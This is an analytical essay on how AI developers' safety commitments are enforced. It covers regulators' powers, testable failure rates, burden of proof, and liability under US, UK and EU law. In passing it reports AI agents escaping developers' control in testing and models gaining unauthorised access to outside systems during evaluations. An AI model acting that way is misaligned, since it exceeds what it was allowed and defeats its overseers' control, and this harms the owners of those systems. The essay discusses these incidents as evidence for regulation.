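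*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak defence to a charge of misleading the public, since other companies' problems don't make OpenAI's statements true. It could help against the unfairness claim if OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry.

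The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven. Attorney General Rob Bonta was still introducing it to readers of his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Garrett Baker, a reader of Vinyas's summary, thought the case would move too slowly to have any effect unless the state seeks a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial.

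### Europe's powers and the size of the penalties

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so even here one leak from a careful company shouldn't lead to a fine.

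The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information or giving misleading answers, which matters because enforcers depend on the company for most of their evidence. The California Attorney General's Office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The office says in its complaint that it had received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages by the time it sued. European officials also have a better starting point, because OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as only the public summary of the safety framework it keeps under the EU's Code of Practice.

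The maximum penalties vary enormously:

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million. California's $1 million penalty is about half an hour of that company's revenue, so a financial penalty under SB 53 is unlikely to change a decision about releasing a valuable model. The publicity and the risk of a court order probably matter more.

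The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest figure in the table but could produce the largest penalty, depending on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The maximum penalty for each defendant would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers as a separate violation.

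### What makes a promised failure rate checkable

A regulator can check a promise about probability if the company fixes enough details in advance. For the misuse filter, the company could write:

> Before each release, we will send the filter 59,900 forbidden requests, chosen by an outside laboratory from a collection we have never seen. We will release the model only if the filter blocks all of them. We will report any departure from this procedure to the regulator within seven days.

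This replaces "acceptable levels" with a *fixed measure*, failures per forbidden request. The *test protocol* is also fixed, so the company can't extend the test after a failure or replace the difficult requests. Blocking all 59,900 requests would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests is below 1 in 20,000. If the promised limit is 1 in 10,000, the company has a *named margin* of two. That may be far too small to allow for attackers more skilled than the laboratory, but a critic can now argue for a margin of ten, which is impossible when a company promises only an "appropriate" one.

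Like any test that allows no failures, this one would reject many filters that meet the limit, so a real company would probably choose a longer test that allows a few failures. The laboratory and the company would also need to agree on a definition of "forbidden request".

*Logged deviations* would reduce the incentive to be vague if the law imposed little or no penalty for deviations a company reported promptly and a heavy penalty for those it concealed. Company A could then admit to sending 28,000 requests instead of the 30,000 it had promised, without regretting that its promise was precise. The regulator could still object if the company reported a deviation before every release.

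Finally, the regulator or an independent evaluator needs *outside access* to the test results, the logs and preferably the filter itself. The 80 losses of control at OpenAI show why the logs matter. Eighty in 1,000 test runs would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in 10 million would be 1 in 125,000. OpenAI has the number of runs, and the Attorney General's office can't tell which rate is closer to the truth without it.

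## Burden of proof: who must show what, and how surely

A regulator that can't tell whether 80 losses of control are many or few still has to decide what to do. The burden of proof settles such cases, because the side that bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about frontier AI is often inconclusive, so who bears the burden can matter more than how the threshold is worded.

### One test result, two decisions

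Suppose an outside laboratory sends 30,000 forbidden requests to the misuse filter and three get through. At 95% confidence, this result doesn't establish whether the filter meets the promised limit of 1 in 10,000. The company would therefore release the model if the rule is "deploy unless shown dangerous", but hold it back if the rule is "deploy only if shown safe".

A different threshold would probably have led to the same two decisions. With three failures in 30,000 requests, the test is inconclusive for any limit between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 36,000. A regulator could make the limit more than twice as loose or three times as strict without changing either decision, whereas changing the default reverses the outcome. The threshold matters more with much more data. With 300 failures in 3 million requests, the inconclusive range shrinks to between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 11,000, but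 nobody has that much data on whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The default also affects a company's incentive to test. If it may deploy a model unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, it gains little from a test that might reveal danger. If it has to show that the model is safe, it must keep testing until the data are good enough, and the public may wait months for a model that was safe all along.

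### Section 40 and the dumper truck

British health and safety law puts the burden of proof on the employer, even in a criminal trial. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), an employer accused of not doing everything reasonably practicable must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". When a member of Parliament asked in February 1975 for this burden to be moved to the prosecution, Harold Walker answered "No" for the government (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, 1975). He pointed out that these defendants would already have considered what was practicable, because their duty required it. They should therefore have the evidence, which a prosecutor would have to reconstruct.

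*R v Chargot* (2008) shows how much this helps the prosecution. Shaun Riley died on a building site in 2003 when his dumper truck tipped over and buried him in soil. According to the law firm CMS's *R v Chargot*, nobody witnessed the accident or ever established its precise cause. But investigators found that Riley wasn't wearing a seat belt, and that the site had provided no training and carried out no risk assessments.

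In *Chargot*, two companies and a director appealed against their convictions, arguing that the prosecution had to prove exactly what they had done wrong. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected that argument. Lord Hope's leading judgment, quoted in the Court of Appeal's *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), reads the Act's general duties as prescribing a result. The prosecution has to prove only that the employer didn't achieve that result, and when someone gets hurt at work "the facts will speak for themselves". The employer must then prove its defence. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), judges had warned that proving a breach is "not a formality", for instance when the cause of an accident is unknown. The convictions in *Chargot* were upheld even though the cause was unknown there too.

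In these trials, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk, while the employer has to prove its defence only on the balance of probabilities. Jurors who think there is a 30% chance that the employer did everything reasonably practicable must therefore convict, although a 30% chance of innocence would lead to an acquittal in an ordinary criminal trial.

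That is harsh, and Lord Hope had to explain why it was compatible with the presumption of innocence. *Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reproduces his answer. It is unfair to make a person caught carrying drugs prove he didn't know what was in the bag, because he may honestly not have known. But a trader selling branded goods can be expected to check where they came from. Lord Hope thought employers were like the trader, because they can reasonably be expected to accept their safety duties and have the means to fulfil them. The blogger approvingly called this reasoning "almost casual".

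AI developers resemble the trader even more closely, since they run the tests and keep the logs. The comparison is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to measure, because a developer may know as little about them as the man with the bag.

The courts require the risk to be more than trivial or fanciful, and if nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must identify the risk and prove it. But it doesn't have to prove that the employer should have foreseen the danger. In *EGS*, an electric gate crushed and killed a nine-year-old boy after he reached through a 160 mm gap beside it and pressed the exit button. An industry witness accepted that it was common practice to put the button there. The trial judge stopped this part of the case, partly because he thought the prosecution couldn't show that the risk was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal allowed that part to resume, though the installer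 could still raise foreseeability in its defence.

### Benzene and the missing finding

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. High exposure to benzene causes leukaemia, but the evidence of harm at or below 10 parts per million was thin. One study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been normal. The study did not present this as proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with much higher exposure.

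OSHA filled the gap by presuming that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and then set the limit as low as the affected industries could manage. The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980), usually called the Benzene case. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million posed a significant risk.

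Only two other justices joined the passage containing those words. A fourth, Justice Powell, joined a later passage holding that OSHA had exceeded its power by making industry prove that a safe level exists. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for the result on other grounds, and four justices dissented. The case is therefore stronger authority for rejecting OSHA's presumption than for adopting "more likely than not" as the exact standard.

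Stevens worried about how far the presumption would reach. A government list named 2,415 possible workplace carcinogens, and OSHA could have required very expensive precautions for each one it considered proven, however small the risk. The benzene rule alone required about $266 million in equipment and would have reduced exposure for about 35,000 workers. Stevens also called industry's burden "concededly impossible", since even industry's own witnesses accepted that only zero exposure would protect every worker with absolute certainty. Requiring proof of safety that nobody can give therefore amounts to a ban, or to the strictest limit the industry can survive.

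Justice Marshall objected in his dissent that OSHA would have to either wait for workers to die or "deceive the public" by calling a risk significant on inadequate evidence. Stevens replied that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty, and could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. This is a large concession, because a regulator that may assume the worst plausible relationship between dose and cancer can often meet the burden with data that would otherwise be inconclusive.

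OSHA might even have met this burden with its opponents' numbers. An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for each worker. Stevens gave 1 in 1,000 as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might well consider significant, and 1 in a billion as one that clearly isn't. But OSHA had refused to rely on the witness's estimate, and it never found that the risk was significant because its own policy didn't require that finding.

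### Oyster Creek and the request for 95%

An applicant for a nuclear licence has to prove its case, as the maker of a new medical device does. The owner of Oyster Creek, a nuclear power station in New Jersey, wanted to run it for another 20 years. Water had corroded the steel shell around the reactor in the 1980s, and the owner had cleaned and coated the steel. It proposed to measure the steel's thickness every four years, but local and environmental groups argued that this wasn't often enough.

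A licensing board found that the thinnest part of the steel had at least 0.064 inches to spare. If the steel corroded at all, it would lose at most about 0.0035 inches a year, or 0.014 inches between measurements. At that rate the margin would last about 18 years, slightly less than the new licence, so the safety argument relied on the owner measuring the steel and acting on the results. The board concluded that there was "reasonable assurance" of safety.

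The opponents appealed, arguing that reasonable assurance meant 95% confidence that the steel would stay thick enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2009) rejected this, holding that reasonable assurance depends on sound technical judgement and compliance with the regulations, not on "a 95% (or any other percent) confidence level". The owner had to prove that it more likely than not complied, the "preponderance of the evidence" standard. The opponents also claimed that the owner and the Commission's staff had accepted the 95% figure, but both had testified that no rule or industry practice required it for these measurements.

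The Commission had good reasons to avoid a fixed percentage. A confidence level calculated from thickness readings accounts for errors in those readings, but not for the chance that the coating fails or a leak goes unnoticed. During the 2008 refuelling, inspectors found a rust stain and a small blister in the coating. The stain was also visible in a 2006 video made for another purpose. The owner calculated that corrosion under the blister had removed only 0.0034 inches of steel.

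The disadvantage is that nobody can say in advance how much evidence is enough. One of the board's judges accepted its other findings but did not agree that there was reasonable assurance of the required safety factor for the whole 20 years. He wanted a more realistic computer analysis of the shell. If the standard had been a percentage, the judges could at least have argued about whether the evidence met it. The Commission reaffirmed its confidence in the four-year plan but told its staff to review the owner's structural analysis more closely.

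### How 95% confidence differs from a standard of proof

Even if the Commission had accepted the opponents' percentage, it would still have needed a standard of proof. The 95% figure limits how often a bad product passes the test, while a standard of proof sets how likely the claim must be, given all the evidence. The civil standard, "more likely than not", means a probability above 50%. The criminal standard is far higher, though courts generally refuse to give a percentage for it.

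A product that passes a safety test at 95% confidence can be much less than 95% likely to be safe. Suppose developers submit 100 misuse filters, of which only ten meet the safety limit. Good filters pass the test 90% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. On average, nine good filters and 4.5 bad ones will pass, so a filter that passes has a two-thirds chance of being good. That would meet the standard of proof in a civil court but not in a criminal one. If 90 of the 100 filters were good, a filter that passed the same test would be more than 99% likely to be good.

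The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of all filters are good, and a bad one passes a shorter test 20% of the time. The developer can claim only 80% confidence, but a filter that passes is about 82% likely to be good. A developer that had promised 95% confidence would breach that promise by releasing this filter, even though a civil court could easily find that the filter was probably safe.

### Where to draw the line

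How sure someone should be before restricting a model depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *a* the cost of restricting a safe model, and *b* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, because it is a mistake only if the model is safe. Releasing it has an expected cost of pb. Restricting is therefore better when

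(1 − p)a < pb, which means p > a / (a + b).

If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as costly as restricting a safe one, the line is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

| Cost of wrongly releasing, compared with wrongly restricting | Restrict if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% |

The usual standards of proof fit this pattern. In most civil cases, a mistake harms either side about equally, so the threshold for proof is a 50% probability. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal and puts the threshold for conviction at 91%.

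"Deploy unless it is more likely than not dangerous" is therefore the right rule only if releasing a dangerous model is exactly as bad as restricting a safe one. It is clearly worse when the model might help someone cause a pandemic. But the formula also doesn't support restricting every model that nobody has proved safe. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the company should release the model.

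People will disagree about *a* and *b*, partly because a company bears most of the cost of a needless delay while the public bears most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the total harm is 99 times the cost of delay but the company would bear only a tenth of that harm, its own line is about 9% instead of 1%. It could follow the formula honestly and still take nine times as much risk as the public should accept. This is a good reason for someone other than the company to set the line.

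### Decisions made because nobody could rule out danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards in May 2025, although it had not established that the model could give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. Its policy at the time required staff to show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold, so an inconclusive result was enough to require stronger safeguards.

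OpenAI made a similar decision that July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Its "high" cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was also a precaution, and it led to extra safeguards. The evidence on the same model's long-range autonomy was weak too, but OpenAI accepted its experts' judgement that the ability was missing and did not add safeguards for it.

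Precaution was fairly cheap in these cases, because both companies could add safeguards and still release the product. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, extra filters would cost $10 million, and withholding the model would cost $1 billion. If either measure would prevent the catastrophe, the filters are worth adding once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%, but withholding the model is worth it only above 10%. A company that can't rule out a 2% chance should therefore add the filters and release the model. The two companies' decisions to add safeguards are weak evidence of what either would do if the only adequate precaution were to withhold the model.

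"We can't rule it out" is also vague about how likely the danger is. The probability could be 0.2% or 40%, and the right response may be quite different in each case. A company that uses this phrase should say how low the probability must be before it considers a danger ruled out.

The laws mostly let developers decide what to show and how surely. The American state laws don't make a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and the state has to prove any breach. Europe's Code of Practice moves some of the burden to the developer by requiring a written justification. Some product liability laws also shift the burden by presumption after someone has been hurt.

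### When tests stop ruling anything out

Anthropic admitted that by February 2026 it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the automated research threshold, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the relevant tests.

Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its model is dangerous and wants to get that below 1%. It needs a test result that is at least 11 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If both kinds of model would get nearly full marks, a high score is equally likely from either, and the estimate stays at 10% however often the company repeats the test.

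Anthropic's staff survey could not fill this gap because its lowest answer was "<50% chance". That answer would be enough for a civil court to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, but a company needs a much lower probability to rule that out.

If models are restricted by default, worse tests mean that more of them stay restricted, including safe ones. Developers may eventually face a burden of proof as impossible to meet as the one OSHA put on the benzene industry. If models are released by default, worse tests mean that developers have less to prove about a model, even though they also understand it less. Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped the general promise to hold back a model when the company couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate.

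A developer could keep that promise without proving the impossible. In both *Chargot* and Oyster Creek, the party with the evidence bore the burden of proof, but it had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. When the risks are catastrophic, that standard is too low for showing that a model is safe. It is more reasonable for narrower questions, such as whether the company ran the promised tests and whether a better safeguard was practicable.

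A developer that can't reduce its uncertainty through testing can also justify release by reducing the possible harm. At a 10% chance of danger, release is justified only if the harm would be less than nine times the loss from restriction. If the harm would be 99 times that loss, the developer has to cut it more than elevenfold, perhaps by giving the model to a few vetted customers or limiting what it can do without human approval.

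## Liability: what the wording changes after harm occurs

Suppose a user gets past the misuse filter, follows the model's instructions for making a toxic gas and injures a neighbour who has never used the chatbot. The user has no money, so the neighbour sues the developer for $5 million. In the United States, she could argue that the company was negligent, that it broke a statute, that its product was defective, or that it made a false promise or broke one. The wording of the company's safety commitment can help her with one of these claims and make no difference to another.

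| Route | "We ensure no user gets such help" | "We take reasonable care" | "The risk is very low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Helps her a little, as evidence of what the company thought feasible | Little effect, since the law usually requires this anyway | Helps the company if good tests support it, and helps her if it shows that the company knew of the danger |
| Breach of statute | Helps her if the company must follow the document containing it | Helps the company | Helps her only if the company had no sensible basis for it |
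| Strict product liability | Helps her where consumers' expectations matter | Little effect, since care is no defence | Helps the company slightly, by lowering expectations |
| False or broken promise | Helps a customer, but rarely a bystander | Helps the company | Helps the company if the opinion is sincere and has a basis |

### Negligence and the price of a second filter

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

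B < P × L,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose the filter receives 200,000 forbidden requests a year and lets through 1 in 10,000, or 20. If one leak in 100 leads to a $5 million injury, the expected loss is 20 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $1 million a year. A second filter that stops 90% of the leaks would reduce that loss by $900,000. The company was negligent under Hand's formula if that filter would have cost $600,000 a year, but not if it would have cost $2 million. The stricter British test in *Edwards* might have required even the $2 million filter, because its cost isn't obviously out of all proportion to the benefit.

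A company that publishes a failure rate gives the neighbour a value for *P*. If it also publishes a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000, her lawyer will prefer that figure because it raises the saving to $2.7 million and makes the expensive filter look worth buying. The formula should use an average over the possible rates, which is usually closer to the best estimate, but jurors may not see the difference between that average and the upper bound.

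A promise to "ensure" doesn't normally raise the standard of care, because the court decides what was reasonable. Most American courts don't treat a breach of a company's own policy as automatic proof of negligence, though jurors may hear about the breach.

The promise may matter more in deciding whether the developer owed the neighbour any duty. Courts hesitate to hold a business liable for a stranger's crime, but someone who takes on a protective task can owe a duty to third parties, for example if others relied on that person to do it. If another company offered the chatbot to its own customers and left out a filter because the developer had promised to screen requests, the neighbour could argue that the developer had taken on the screening.

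### Borrowing a duty from a statute

In many American states, breaking a safety statute counts as negligence, or at least creates a presumption of it, if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of injury. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a single leak could breach the statute if the developer's framework contains "we ensure".

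The neighbour may still be unable to use it. SB 53 targets large-scale catastrophes, and a court could decide that it wasn't meant to prevent the poisoning of one neighbour. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the new frontier AI law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law creates no private right of action, so she can't sue under it, but that alone doesn't stop her from suing for negligence.

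In 2013, Parliament ended most civil claims by British workers for breach of health and safety regulations. An injured worker now usually has to prove negligence, even where the employer would bear the burden of proof in a criminal trial over the same accident.

### A leak is not yet a defect

Under strict product liability, the neighbour has to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. One leak doesn't prove a defect, just as one crash doesn't prove that a car was badly designed. Many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, a test that uses most of Hand's formula.

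California's courts are more generous to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. An advertisement saying that the filter "ensures" safety would support her case, but if the company had published a failure rate, it could more easily argue that nobody should have expected perfection. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and this shift in the burden of proof could decide the case.

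Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot maker Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The neighbour would therefore blame the filter's design, and the company would reply that her injury came from information.

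### Warranties, sales talk and sincere opinions

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, a seller's factual statement or promise about goods is an *express warranty* if it forms part of the basis of the bargain. The seller needn't use the word "guarantee" or intend to make a warranty. Puffery and opinion don't count, so "our filter blocks at least 9,999 in 10,000 forbidden requests" is a good candidate for a warranty, but "our filter is robust" probably isn't. A warranty works like a duty of result, so a seller who breaches it can't escape liability by showing that it took care.

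The neighbour didn't buy or rely on anything, so this kind of claim would probably fail for her. A business customer that had to pay her could use it to recover the money if the contract didn't exclude such claims and a court applied rules written for goods to an online service.

"We believe the risk is very low" raises a different problem because it is an opinion. The US Supreme Court ruled on statements of opinion in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued the company over payments from drug manufacturers, and investors argued that the statement had been false.

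The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead investors if it contains a false factual claim, or if it leaves out facts about how the company formed the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company need not mention every piece of contrary evidence, however, because investors can't assume that every known fact supports the opinion.

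For AI developers, the result is close to SB 53's rule on misleading statements. Calling a risk "very low" could mislead investors if the developer had run no tests or its own staff had strongly objected. "We believe the risk is very low because our filters screen every conversation" includes a factual claim about the filters. That claim would be false if the filters were off for some users, as Anthropic's were for its contractors until April 2026.

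*Omnicare* concerned investors suing under securities law, and it wouldn't give the neighbour a claim. But it suggests a sensible rule for risk statements generally, that a company should disclose what kind of evidence it has and how much.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue over a misleading registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, is accordingly careful in its wording. The cover mentions the company's "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. It describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as there to "help ensure" that management responsibly balances the company's goals. "Help ensure" is weaker than "ensure", and it applies to how the company is managed rather than to whether the outcome is safe.

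The description of releases is procedural too. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in the filing that it decides on development and deployment case by case, and that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict it or withhold it from general use. An investor would find it hard to prove that Anthropic had broken this commitment, because releasing or withholding almost any model would be consistent with it.

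Anthropic warns in its S-1 risk factors that it would suffer if its safeguards "fail to prevent" misuse (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also warns that models may improve faster than it can "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*), and it expects it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

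Such warnings protect the company only if they are accurate about the past. Courts have allowed investors to sue companies that warned something might happen when it already had. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations, and that disclosure makes it harder to accuse the company of presenting past incidents as possibilities.

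Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, apart from letting evaluators work inside the company. A month later Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model, so the cautious wording didn't stop it from doing more than it had promised.

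Few people can enforce what the filing does promise. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against the public good, but experts cited in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say it has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that good. Delaware law lets shareholders with a fairly small stake sue over the balance, but not members of the public such as the neighbour. Sharma reports that outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement need much more, at least 10% of the relevant voting power, which they must hold for a year and keep throughout the lawsuit.

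### When official approval blocks the claim

A company's promises matter less if a regulator's approval prevents the injured person from suing. Two American cases involving the manufacturer Medtronic show that whether the person can sue depends on the kind of approval.

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device after checking only whether it was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Such reviews took about 20 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her claims to go ahead. A federal statute bars states from adding to or departing from federal requirements for a device, but the FDA hadn't required any particular design for this pacemaker or checked whether it was safe.

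Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when his doctor inflated a balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure and it burst in his artery. The catheter had received premarket approval from the FDA, which weighs a device's benefits against its risks and spends about 1,200 hours on an application. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to make design changes that affect safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that a jury verdict requiring a safer design would conflict with those federal requirements, so Riegel couldn't bring his main claims.

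Justice Scalia argued for the majority that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom the same design helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedies when it passed a law to make devices safer. Even after *Riegel*, patients can sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's rules. The trial judge had also let a claim proceed that Medtronic broke an express warranty, though the company later won on the facts. A company can therefore lose some of the protection that approval gives by promising more than the regulator required.

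No American statute provides for anything like premarket approval of frontier models. Publishing a framework under SB 53 is even further from it than the 20-hour review in *Lohr*, because no official has to decide whether the framework is good enough. Developers should logically have to undergo scrutiny comparable to that in *Riegel* before receiving the protection it gave device makers.

### Jurors and companies that did the sums

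In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people were burned when their Chevrolet Malibu caught fire. The claimants cited a 1973 internal memo that estimated the cost of deaths from such fires at $2.40 per car, and argued that a safer design would have cost $8.59 per car. The trial judge cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish the calculation itself. Almost 500 jury-eligible adults read a case about a car company whose faulty electrical systems caused fatal fires. Preventing each death would have cost about $4 million. Participants read different accounts of what the company had done before deciding not to change the design.

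| What the company had done | Median punitive award |
|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | About $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the usual court award | About $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million | About $10 million |

Mock jurors gave the harshest punishment to the company that put the highest value on life, ten times that given to the company that hadn't done the calculation. Viscusi's explanation is that the higher figure gave jurors a larger number to start from. If real juries behave this way, lawyers have good reason to advise clients against writing down risk estimates.

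Real trials have more safeguards than Viscusi's study. His participants read short summaries, whereas real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate. Judges can also reduce an award, and since 2003 the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For the neighbour's $5 million injury, that would usually keep punitive damages below $50 million.

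Published estimates could plausibly hurt an AI developer in the same way. A claimant's lawyer would want to read a jury the 10% to 25% probability that Dario Amodei has put on AI destroying humanity. The State of AI, a website, said of the share offering that a company using its staff's own language about the danger gives claimants' lawyers a useful admission, while one that softens the language risks being contradicted by its own researchers.

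The companies in Viscusi's study, however, had decided that saving lives cost too much, whereas most AI risk reports estimate a danger without putting a price on the victims. The experiment can't separate jurors' dislike of weighing lives against money from their dislike of estimating a risk at all. An AI developer could also show the jury what it did because of the estimate, such as adding a second filter. Researchers could easily rerun the experiment with an AI company, comparing "very low risk", "below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence" and no estimate. I expect the number would do the company some harm, but less than putting a price on lives did in Viscusi's study.

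### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 will make it easier for European claimants to bring claims. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it can also cover an older model if the developer substantially modifies it after that date.

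The neighbour would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She wouldn't need to prove negligence or a contract with the company. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A warning that the filter sometimes fails can't by itself make a defective product safe, and the company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability. The user's crime doesn't reduce her claim if a defect contributed to the injury.

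If she can make a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. Courts must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered.
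- The product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The disclosure rule covers evidence at the company's disposal, so a developer that never kept logs might avoid the presumption for failing to disclose them. However, the missing logs would help the claimant show that proof was excessively difficult.

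A promise in a voluntary framework isn't a mandatory requirement, so breaking one that says "we ensure" doesn't trigger the presumption. Violating the AI Act might trigger it, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. The presumption also helps less when the legal duty is vague, since lawyers could argue about whether a duty to "mitigate" systemic risk is a product safety requirement.

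The neighbour's biggest difficulty may be that the Directive doesn't count information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the European Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed wrong health advice, because the physical newspaper wasn't defective. The neighbour would have to persuade the court that her case is about a defective filter, not dangerous text. Unless a country has removed this defence, developers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Careful test records would help a company show this.

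### Protection in return for a safety report

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill to protect developers from some of these claims. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, though critics called it unusually permissive. Under the bill's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before release.

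A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from an AI acting on its own in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The bill would therefore not affect the neighbour's claim. If the same leak had led to an attack that seriously injured 100 people, the company could have escaped liability to them.

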